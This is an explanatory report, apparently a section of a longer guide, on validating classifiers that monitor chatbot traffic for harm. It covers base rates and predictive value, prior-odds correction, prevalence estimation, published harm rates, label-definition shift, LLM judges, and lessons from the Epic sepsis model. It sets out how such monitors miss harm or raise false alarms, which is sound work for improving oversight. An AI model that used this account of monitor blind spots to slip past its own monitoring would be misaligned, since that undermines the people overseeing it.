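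Generated prompts can make a user's intent clearer than real ones do, even when they are designed to be difficult. For every narrow type of harm, the pipeline in *HaloGuard 1.0* creates harmless prompts that use the same vocabulary as harmful ones. A request for help with arson, for example, might be paired with a question about how investigators detect accelerants. These harmless prompts make up 47.9% of the corpus, more than the harmful ones, and they train the classifier on the distinction that keyword matching gets wrong. But the generator frames them around one of nine legitimate purposes, such as legal or historical research, which keeps their intent fairly clear. A real user who asks about accelerants may give no purpose at all.

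A test set with added difficult cases may contain too many of them for its overall error rate to be realistic. Reporting error rates separately for easy and difficult cases, as Kramár and colleagues do, is more useful because an operator can then combine them in the proportions expected in a particular product. If 2% of a general chatbot's harmless prompts were difficult security questions, the selected probe's figures would imply a false positive rate of about 0.8%. On a site for training security professionals, where such questions might make up 60% of harmless prompts, the same probe with the same threshold would have a false positive rate of about 4.3%.

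## How the rarity of harm changes what a flag means

Harmful conversations often make up half of a synthetic set, but in real traffic they may be one in a thousand or fewer. So even if a monitor had the same error rates on both, nearly all its flags could be correct on the synthetic set but false alarms in real traffic.

### Predictive value

Call the monitor's sensitivity Se, its false positive rate F and the prevalence π. The share of all conversations that are harmful and flagged is Se × π. The share that are harmless and flagged is F × (1 − π). Positive predictive value is the first of these divided by their sum:

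PPV = Se·π / (Se·π + F·(1 − π))

On a test set that is half harmful, a monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% has a predictive value of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.005), or 98.9%. If only 0.1% of conversations are harmful, its predictive value falls to 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 8.3%. In a million such conversations, the monitor flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones but also 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so about 11 in every 12 flags are wrong.

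The table gives the predictive value of a monitor with 90% sensitivity:

| Prevalence | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 90.1% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 47.4% | 90.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47.4% |

When harm is rare, a flag's predictive value depends far more on the false positive rate than on sensitivity. At a prevalence of 0.1%, raising the first monitor's sensitivity from 90% to 100% would increase its predictive value only from 8.3% to 9.1%.

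Very low false positive rates are hard to measure with a small test set. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n harmless conversations, the upper 95% confidence limit for its false positive rate is about 3/n. A perfect result on 1,000 harmless dialogues is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%. At that rate, with a prevalence of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%, only 23% of flagged conversations would be harmful. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm, and they have to resemble the ones the monitor will be used on.

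The same arithmetic explains the appeal of sending flagged conversations to a second monitor. Of the conversations it receives, 8.3% are harmful, compared with 0.1% of all traffic. If it has the same error rates as the first monitor and their errors are independent, 89% of the conversations that both flag are harmful, though both flag only 81% of harmful conversations. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because the two monitors are likely to wrongly flag the same harmless security questions.

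### Correcting a score for a new prevalence

Prevalence also changes what an individual score means. The correction is easiest to derive with odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a conversation x is harmful are

odds(harmful | x) = π / (1 − π) × P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless)

The first factor is the prior odds, which depend only on prevalence. The second is the likelihood ratio: how much more common this conversation is among harmful ones than among harmless ones. If only the prevalence changes, the likelihood ratio stays the same and cancels out when one divides the new odds by the old ones. That leaves

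new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the same formula for any number of classes.

Suppose a monitor trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations gives a conversation a score of 0.99, which is odds of 99 to 1 that it is harmful. If only 0.1% of real conversations are harmful, the prior odds drop from 1 to 1/999. The corrected odds are then 99/999, or about 0.099, which is a probability of about 0.09.

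After the correction, a score of 0.999 becomes 0.50, and a score of 0.9999 becomes 0.91. Almost all the useful differences therefore lie in the top thousandth of the original scale, and a monitor has to be extremely well calibrated there for the corrected scores to be informative. The correction does not change the AUROC, but it matters when an operator treats scores as probabilities, for example to weigh false alarms against missed threats.

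The formula assumes that harmful conversations look the same in both populations, and that harmless ones do too. Statisticians call this label shift. The assumption is reasonable for a disease whose symptoms stay the same while the number of patients rises. Saerens and colleagues note that it requires developers to have chosen their training examples by class alone. A pipeline that discards ambiguous dialogues violates this condition because it also selects by content.

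Differences in length, style and kind of conversation also violate the assumption that error rates stay the same between test data and real traffic. In the previous section's example, borderline cases lowered a monitor's sensitivity from 95% to 81% and raised its false positive rate from 1% to 2.9%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the error rates from the easy test set imply that 8.7% of flags are correct, while the realistic rates imply 2.7%. Adjusting the prior odds cannot correct this overestimate, because the likelihood ratios from the easy test set are wrong.

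*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tests a jailbreak detector on synthetic harmless conversations and on 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, and finds that the synthetic ones overstate its performance. The synthetic conversations were mostly two turns long, polished and free of emotionally intense content. A developer with labelled real conversations could use them to fit a new intercept and slope to the classifier's scores, instead of assuming that synthetic results hold for real traffic.

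### Estimating an unknown prevalence

Nobody knows before launch how common a given harm will be. Afterwards, the operator can estimate its prevalence from flag counts or classifier scores, using one of three related methods.

The oldest is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978. The flag rate f is the sum of the correct and false flags, Se·π + F·(1 − π). Solving for π gives

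π = (f − F) / (Se − F)

If a monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate flags 1.1% of traffic, the estimated prevalence is (1.1% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or about 0.11%. But if the false positive rate is really 1.1%, the estimate is zero, and at 1.2% it is negative. An error in sensitivity changes the estimate less. With a sensitivity of 60% and the original false positive rate, the estimate would be 0.17%.

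The method can give negative estimates. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that this happens when no prevalence could have produced the observed flag rate at the assumed error rates. They also apply the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a prevalence anywhere from zero to almost 10%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 women without HIV.

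A monitor would need a much larger validation set. With a false positive rate of about 1%, estimating a prevalence of 0.11% with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points takes about 50,000 correctly labelled harmless conversations, no matter how many unlabelled ones the operator has. If those conversations came from a random sample of real traffic, the operator could estimate prevalence by counting the harmful conversations in that sample, with a standard error of about 0.015 percentage points.

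*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. An LLM judge read each conversation four times. Clinicians who had not seen its verdicts reviewed a random sample of 600 and found such signs in 6. When a flag required three of the four readings to agree, the judge flagged 11 of the 600, including all 6, for a predictive value of 54.5% (6 of 11) and a false positive rate of 0.84% (5 of 594).

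By the same rule, the judge flagged 482 of the 20,000 conversations, or 2.4%. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives a prevalence of 1.6%. However, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's false positive rate runs from 0.3% to 1.9%, and over that range the estimate falls from 2.1% to 0.5%. The clinicians' own count gives 1.0%, with an interval of about 0.5% to 2.2%, so the judge's verdicts on the other 19,400 conversations barely narrowed the range.

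Raising the threshold can make the prevalence estimate less sensitive to errors in the false positive rate. If a stricter setting catches only half the harm but has a false positive rate of 0.01%, misjudging that rate by a tenth of its value moves the estimate by only 0.002 percentage points. At a false positive rate of 1%, the same relative error moves it by 0.11 points.

Saerens and colleagues estimate prevalence from the scores instead of counting flags, using a form of the EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm. It starts from the training prevalence, corrects every live score with the prior-odds formula, takes the average of the corrected scores as the new prevalence, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. Suppose a monitor trained on a balanced set gives four live conversations scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The first three estimates are 0.325, 0.255 and 0.227, and later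 ones settle at about 0.20.

In an experiment with artificial data, Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on balanced classes and tested them on sets where one class made up as little as 10% of the examples. At that lowest prevalence, the EM method estimated 14.7% on average, and a method equivalent to Rogan–Gladen estimated 18.1%. Both estimates were too close to the training set's 50%. An error of 4.7 points is tolerable when the true prevalence is 10%, but the same error would be 47 times the true figure at a prevalence of 0.1%. The EM method also needs well-calibrated scores, which monitors often lack.

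Black-box shift estimation, by Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, does not need calibrated scores. It extends the idea behind Rogan–Gladen to any number of classes, such as ordinary requests, cyberattacks and threats of violence. The developer first uses labelled data to measure how often the classifier assigns each true class to each predicted class. The share of live traffic that the classifier assigns to class i is then

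q(predicted i) = Σⱼ p(predicted i | true j) × q(true j)

Each predicted class has one such equation, and solving them together gives the live prevalence of every class. With two classes, the result is the Rogan–Gladen formula. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on the true prevalences as the samples grow, but the error is larger when the classifier often confuses the classes. Estimates for rare classes can again be negative, and the method then sets the weights of those classes to zero when retraining the classifier. They tested the method on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, with simulated changes in prevalence.

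Lipton and colleagues recommend equal classes in training when the live prevalence is unknown, so a balanced synthetic set is not a mistake in itself. They also suggest testing the label-shift assumption by reweighting the labelled examples to the estimated prevalence and checking whether they resemble the unlabelled live data. For a harm monitor, that would mean comparing real traffic with a mixture of roughly 999 generated harmless dialogues for every harmful one. Generated dialogues would probably fail, given the differences already described. Even if they passed, that would be almost no evidence that the harmful dialogues resemble real ones, because they make up so little of the mixture.

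### Published rates of harm in chatbot traffic

Companies and researchers have published several rates that an operator could use as a starting point. They count different things:

| Traffic | What counts | Rate | Who or what applied the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users | OpenAI's detection system |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Possible suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% of messages | OpenAI's detection system |
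| ChatGPT, 2025 | Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users; 0.01% of messages | OpenAI's detection system |
| Claude.ai, December 2025 | Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | Prompted Claude models |
| Claude.ai, December 2025 | Severe user vulnerability | About 0.3% of conversations | Prompted Claude models |
| Ash, late 2025 | Suicidal thoughts or self-injury | 1.0% of conversations | Clinicians |
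| Chatbot Arena and a related demo, 2023 | Abuse or coercion of the chatbot | 0.90% of user messages | Word patterns and a moderation model, corrected for false alarms |

The ChatGPT figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The rate per user is higher partly because one message is enough to count someone for the whole week. The definitions also differ, since the user rate covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the message rate also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. A monitor that scores single messages with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate has a predictive value of 4.3% at the message rate, but an operator who used the user rate instead would calculate 11.9%.

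OpenAI describes these as initial estimates that may change materially. It compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It published no error rates for its detection system alongside the estimates. If 0.05% is just the share of messages that the system flagged, the true rate could be higher or lower. It would be about 0.01% if the system had a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.04%, and 0.1% if it had a sensitivity of 50% and no false positives.

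The Claude.ai rates raise a similar problem. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In validation, the first step kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have kept, so the study probably misses some cases. More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. That is weak support for the "severe" rates, because a model that rated every moderate case as severe could still reach that figure. The large sample makes the confidence intervals narrow, but they reflect only sampling error, not the models' mistakes.

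The wording of the labelling prompt can also cause errors. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that when a prompt asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. It advises researchers to include a "nothing notable" option and not to base strong claims about how common a harm is on Claude's cluster descriptions.

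A classifier may also flag more than the harm being measured. In a December 2025 post, Anthropic said that its suicide and self-harm classifier on Claude.ai also flags fiction about these subjects. That makes sense for a monitor that displays a crisis line, but its flag rate would overstate the number of people at risk.

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, show how much a correction for false alarms can matter. They searched 1.5 million user messages, mostly from a website where people compare chatbots, for insults, threats and attempts to override the chatbot's rules. A list of word patterns and an existing moderation model together flagged 3.00% of messages. An LLM judge then checked samples of the flags:

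| Flagged by | Messages | Share judged correct | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Moderation model only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |

The total is about 13,470 messages, or 0.90%. It excludes false alarms but also leaves out harmful messages that both detectors missed, and the researchers found 4 of those among just 29 unflagged messages. Zeng and colleagues caution that people on such a website often try to provoke the chatbots, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary products.

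Different detectors can produce different rates of toxicity for the same conversations. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five chatbots, the share of conversations with toxic user messages ranged from 6.8% to 9.7% depending on the detection method. The share varied more between chatbots, from roughly 3–4% for Perplexity to 11–13% for Grok.

Despite such differences, people reuse these rates for other products. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) applies OpenAI's 0.15% to users of all the main chatbots in the United States to estimate how many conversations a month involve possible suicidal planning. Any error in the original rate carries over in full to this estimate, and assuming that other chatbots have similar users adds another. The paper notes that this second error matters more as OpenAI's share of users falls.

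Rates also vary within a single product. On Claude.ai, Sharma, McCain and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distorting users' beliefs, values or actions in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of traffic. With 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate on both topics, a monitor for this problem would be right in about 89% of its flags on relationship conversations, but in less than half of those on software conversations.

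## When the label means something different

Correcting for prevalence only works if "harmful" means the same thing in the training data and in real traffic. Synthetic dialogues often take their label from the instruction given to the generator, such as "write a harmful request", whereas a reviewer, a clinician or another model labels real conversations after reading them. Where these two ways of labelling conflict, the monitor has learned a different rule from the one the operator wants to enforce. This is label definition shift, a form of the change in P(Y | X) described earlier.

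### An instruction and a judgement

*Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the usual procedure. The prompt sets a scene, such as reviewing films on a website, then requests a text with a given label, such as "positive", and a word limit. The label therefore comes before the text. If a generator told to write a harmful request produces one that most reviewers would allow, the request is still labelled harmful. A second model used as a filter catches only the mistakes it recognizes.

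Suppose a generator told to write harmful requests mostly produced gore and rarely anything about privacy. A monitor trained on its output might score a violent scene for a novel at 0.8 and a polite request for a stranger's home address at 0.3. The operator's reviewers allow the scene and prohibit the address request. A prevalence correction multiplies the odds of both by the same factor, so the scene still scores higher, and any threshold that flags the address request also flags the scene.

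More data of the same kind doesn't help either. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, split a classifier's expected error into two parts:

expected error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

P is the true probability of each label given the text, P_S is the same probability under the model-written labels, and P̂ is what the classifier learns. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. More training examples shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. If the synthetic labels contradict the reviewers on 8% of conversations, a classifier that reproduced those labels perfectly would still be wrong on 8%. Lu and Smith add that generating the texts as well as the labels introduces another error, because generated texts differ from real ones. In theory, a developer with plenty of unlabelled real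 text should have a model label it instead of generating new text.

Hospitals have the same problem when they define or measure an outcome differently. Suppose a model predicts sepsis after surgery. The hospital that developed it counted a case whenever a doctor recorded the diagnosis, while a second hospital applies fixed criteria to blood tests and vital signs. A patient with mild organ trouble that no doctor recorded is negative in the first hospital and positive in the second. The model will seem to miss such patients, even if it predicts doctors' diagnoses equally well in both places. Raising every predicted risk would correct the average but would not identify the patients whom only the second definition includes. The second hospital could label a sample of its patients both ways to find out how much of the error comes from the definition.

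### Classifiers trained on model-written labels

Lu and Smith kept real texts and changed only the labels, so their experiment isolates the effect of labelling. They used two small language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, to label the training texts. They then trained a classifier called RoBERTa on those labels or on the datasets' original ones, five times in each case. Three of their four datasets are shown here:

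| Dataset | Source of training labels | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Predictions unchanged across five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Original | 93.8% | 93.8% | 90.0% |
| | 3B model | 93.3% | 93.3% | 89.7% |
| | 7B model | 93.0% | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Political manifestos | Original | 83.6% | 79.4% | 82.0% |
| | 3B model | 66.0% | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| | 7B model | 71.5% | 60.6% | 30.5% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | Original | 91.1% | 75.2% | 88.5% |
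| | 3B model | 86.9% | 65.2% | 47.4% |
| | 7B model | 83.9% | 56.5% | 77.5% |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes equally, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. On the tweets, labels from the 7B model lowered accuracy by 7 points but macro-F1 by 19. Lu and Smith examined the errors by hand and found that both the labelling model and the classifier trained on its labels did worse on minority classes. Harm is nearly always the minority class, so a harm monitor can get much worse at detecting it while overall accuracy falls only a little.

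The last column shows the percentage of texts that the classifier labelled the same way in all five training runs. On the manifestos, this was only 30.5% when the classifier was trained on the 7B model's labels. A monitor this unstable could classify many conversations differently after a routine retraining. Using the larger labelling model made predictions less stable on the manifestos but more stable on the tweets.

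Lu and Smith replaced some of the model's labels with original ones, and the improvement depended on which labels they replaced. When they replaced labels that changed with the examples in the prompt, macro-F1 on the tweets rose from 56.5% to 74.1%, almost as high as with all original labels. Replacing the labels the model was least certain about raised it only to 61.4%, so the model's uncertainty was a poor indicator of which labels were wrong.

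Both labelling models were tiny by current standards, so a frontier model would probably make fewer errors than they did. The experiment is stronger evidence that a classifier can inherit its labeller's mistakes than it is of a modern labeller's error rate.

### Subjective tasks

In 2023, the evidence suggested that synthetic data worked for objective tasks but not subjective ones. Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 generate 3,000 texts per label for ten tasks, and 54 crowd workers compared the tasks in pairs to rank them by subjectivity. A classifier trained on the generated texts was nearly as good at detecting spam as one trained on real texts, with a macro-F1 of 93.8% compared with 97.2%. For humour, training on generated texts gave a score of 56.0%, compared with 97.0% for real texts. Across the six most subjective tasks, scores were on average 27.4 points lower with generated texts. Giving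 the generator some real examples to imitate raised the humour score to 86.9%.

Part of the drop may come from a difference in what the label meant rather than from subjectivity. When Li and colleagues asked new annotators to label the humour texts, the annotators agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.06 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Yet the classifier trained on real texts matched the dataset's labels almost perfectly. Those labels must therefore follow some pattern other than what these readers found funny, perhaps the source of each text. A generator told to write something humorous could not have reproduced that pattern.

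Later results are more favourable to model-written labels. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 project in which three language models voted on 48,330 labels for media bias. Classifiers trained on those labels matched ones trained on human labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) studied hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, where annotators have to distinguish hostility to a group from criticism of a policy. On a test set labelled by people, classifiers trained on 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2 outperformed those trained on 3,800 human labels, at about a tenth of the cost.

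The difference in quantity probably helped, as did having only one person label each human training example when the test set used majority votes. The advantage appeared only when GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions as the annotators: whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. With those questions, GPT-5.2 labelled 21.8% of the comments as hostile, compared with 30.2% of the same comments when it answered a single overall question.

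The models in these studies labelled existing texts instead of writing new ones, so the studies don't directly refute the 2023 result. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) still finds many near-duplicates in generated data, even for sentiment analysis, and warns that synthetic labels may miss nuances of human judgement in subjective tasks. But the fact that a task is subjective no longer seems enough reason to expect a model's labels to fail.

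### Different definitions of harm

Even careful human labellers will disagree if they apply different policies. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, describe a monitor for Roblox, a gaming platform with many young users. Its policy has 25 categories, including profanity, political figures and directing users to other platforms. Policy experts labelled a test set of 2,872 exchanges, and a label required the agreement of two out of three experts. The first five models in this table are open safety classifiers:

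| Model | F1 on BeaverTails, a general safety benchmark | F1 on Roblox's test set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.7% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 15.1% |
| NemoGuard | 77.6% | 23.6% |
| BingoGuard | 86.4% | 25.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 84.8% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 83.8% | 66.3% |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 87.3% | 79.6% |

Unfamiliar categories explain only part of the drop. Of the 892 violations in Roblox's test set, 295 concern political figures, sensitive real-world events, profanity or directing users elsewhere. A classifier that missed all 295 but caught every other violation and raised no false alarms would still have an F1 of 80%. The four classifiers that scored below 30% must therefore also have differed from Roblox's experts on more familiar harms, such as hate speech and sexual content, where a platform for children may apply a different standard.

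Synthetic data helped here because Nandwana and colleagues generated it from Roblox's own policy. When they trained their model without it, F1 on the Roblox test set fell from 79.6% to 20.3%. This also removed almost half of the training examples, but the remaining 210,000 or so came from public datasets with other definitions of harm. Generated examples can therefore teach a monitor a particular policy. However, the test set came from staff trying to provoke violations, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor works on ordinary users' conversations.

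Existing benchmarks also differ in what they label. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses one language model to argue that a reply violates a written policy, another to defend the reply, and a third to decide. They then examined cases where the system's verdict differed from a benchmark's label, and changed the label only if all three human auditors agreed with the system's verdict. They changed 14.67% of the labels in their BeaverTails sample and 14.44% of those in ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

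Some changes corrected what the auditors considered plain errors. For example, BeaverTails had labelled a factual answer that mentioned the toxicity of foxglove, a garden plant, as unsafe. But many verdicts changed because the benchmarks measure different things. ToxicChat labels whether a user's message is toxic, and some of its records contain no reply from the chatbot. Under a policy about harmful replies, an empty reply is safe no matter what the user wrote. BeaverTails judges the question and answer together, so a dangerous question followed by a refusal counts as safe. HarmBench tests whether an attack produced a clear instance of the targeted behaviour, a stricter standard than whether the reply gave some useful help.

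The new labels changed every system's measured performance, although the systems' outputs stayed the same. On ToxicChat, CourtGuard's F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.78 and WildGuard's from 0.53 to 0.66. The comparison favours CourtGuard because the auditors examined only cases where it disagreed with the original labels, so every changed label moved towards its verdict. The audit also could not detect cases where CourtGuard and the original label were both wrong.

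### One model family in every role

Such shared errors are hardest to notice when models from one family write the training data, label the test data and judge the monitor's decisions. Suppose clinicians would find signs of suicide risk in 100 conversations in a sample. In 30 of them, the signs are indirect, such as a user talking about giving away their belongings, and the model family treats them as harmless. Its generator therefore rarely writes harmful examples of this kind, and its labeller marks only the other 70 conversations as harmful. If the monitor flags 67 of those 70 and none of the other 30, its measured sensitivity is 96%, but its sensitivity by the clinicians' standard is 67%. A review by another model from the same family would probably confirm the higher figure, and a larger test set would make that figure more precise without correcting the error.

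*Preference Leakage* (2025) gives evidence of a related bias in LLM judges, which favoured models trained on data from a generator related to the judge. The judge and generator were the same model, belonged to the same family, or one was derived from the other. The study concerned general judgements of models' answers, so it supports the mechanism but does not measure how much the bias would inflate a harm monitor's results.

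Using several model families reduces the problem only to the extent that their errors are independent. If three labellers each make independent mistakes on 10% of conversations, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. If they all make the same mistakes, it is wrong on 10%. Different companies' models may share errors because they learned from much of the same text. Human labels on the test set, as in the Roblox study, provide a more independent check.

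### Checking an LLM judge against people

An LLM judge arguably does not have to be perfect, because people also disagree. In the TikTok study, Hakimi and colleagues measured a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.43 to 0.49 among their annotators. A judge that agrees with experts about as often as they agree with one another could be good enough, and it can label far more conversations. But overall agreement alone does not show that it is good enough. If 1% of conversations are harmful, a judge that labels everything harmless agrees with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time.

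A check should therefore report agreement separately for harmful and harmless conversations. Nandwana and colleagues did this for GPT-4o. It caught 90.36% of the violations that human experts had identified, but it also wrongly labelled 9.34% of harmless cases as violations. Those error rates may be adequate for labelling a balanced training set, but if only 0.1% of conversations were harmful, only about 1% of GPT-4o's "harmful" labels would be correct.

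Tests should also report agreement between the judge and people separately for difficult cases, alongside how often people agree with each other on those cases. In the TikTok study, pairs of annotators agreed on more than 90% of comments on clear-cut topics, but only 56–69% on contested ones. A judge that matched people on 65% of the contested comments might be doing as well as another person, but 65% on clear-cut comments would be poor. If a test contains mostly clear-cut cases, average agreement can be high even if the judge does badly on the difficult conversations, where an operator most needs a second opinion.

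Finally, the check needs a rule for resolving disputes, chosen before anyone sees the results. Suleymanov and colleagues required unanimity to overturn a label, so the original label stood whenever their auditors were split. A majority rule could have changed more labels. Hakimi and colleagues used majority votes, then had an expert relabel 120 comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. Reviewers also need to examine a random sample of cases where the monitor and the judge agree, because reviewing only disagreements would miss the errors they share. The clinicians' random sample in the Ash audit made this possible.

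## How to validate a monitor on real traffic

Error rates measured on synthetic dialogues are only an estimate of how a monitor will perform on real conversations. To check that estimate, an operator has to run the monitor on real conversations and have people label some of them. Hospitals learned to make such checks partly through their experience with a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

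### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American health-records software company, released a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model's AUROC, based on three sites. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled three independent studies with 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65, with an interval of 0.61 to 0.70. Results for individual hospitals ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72, all below Epic's range. In one study at the University of Michigan, the model caught 33% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its flags were correct.

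Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the gap. One is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. A harm monitor could have a similar flaw if it reads the chatbot's reply and learns to treat a refusal as a sign of harm. It would then work best on requests the chatbot had already refused, where it is least needed.

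Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. To compare them, they looked up the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each system:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
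| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version ranked patients better than the first in every system, and its AUROC roughly matched Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, but between 74% and 87% of its flags were false alarms. Thresholds also differed widely between systems. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and it could not have learned this from the AUROC. The model did worse in the two systems made up only of specialist centres, where patients are more complex and sepsis more often begins after admission. An operator that buys a monitor, or moves its own monitor to a new product, is in much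 the same position as these hospitals.

### Messages, conversations and users

The Epic sepsis model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, much as a monitor may score every message, so anyone testing it must decide whether to count scores or patients. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did both for the same 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. They used the second version of the model without local adjustment.

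In the patient-level test, each stay had one score. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86. At the threshold that Epic recommends for a first evaluation, 14.5% of flagged stays involved sepsis, or about six false alarms for every correct one. The prediction-level test was hourly. Each hour, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score of the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%, or 24 false alarms for every correct one.

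Part of the gap comes from how the patient-level test selects its scores. It does not count false alarms that patients with sepsis set off more than eight hours before onset. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off a false alarm, because they stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. The gap can be smaller. Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 for single scores predicting sepsis within four hours, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for whole visits.

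Many hospitals mute further alerts for a few hours after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC for single predictions fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. An operator that ignores repeated flags on the same user for a day could miss real warnings in the same way.

Conversation length can distort a monitor's results. Suppose a monitor gives every message a random score, and a conversation's score is the highest among its messages. If harmful conversations have 20 messages and harmless ones have two, then in a comparison of one of each, the highest of the 22 scores belongs to the harmful conversation with probability 20/22, so the AUROC is 0.91 even though the scores are unrelated to the text. A developer can check for this effect by calculating the AUROC with conversation length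 alone as the score.

The best unit for scoring a monitor is usually the one the operator acts on. If the monitor blocks replies, the unit is the reply, and a flag that comes after the chatbot has given out a dangerous recipe should count as a miss. If flagged conversations go to a reviewer who reads them from start to finish, the unit is the conversation, and if the operator suspends accounts, it is the user. As with longer prompts, a larger unit gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If a monitor has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless message, independently of the others, it will flag about 2% of harmless conversations with 20 messages and 63% of harmless users who send 1,000.

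Messages from the same user tend to be similar, so 10,000 messages from 100 users are less informative than 10,000 messages from 10,000 users. To get realistic confidence intervals, a developer should resample whole users rather than single messages.

### Defining the population and drawing the sample

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) divides external validation into five steps: obtaining a suitable dataset, applying the model to it, measuring predictive performance, assessing usefulness and reporting the results. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a report on a prediction model should cover. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has questions for judging such work, 18 of them about evaluation. This guidance is for medicine, but most of it also makes sense for monitors.

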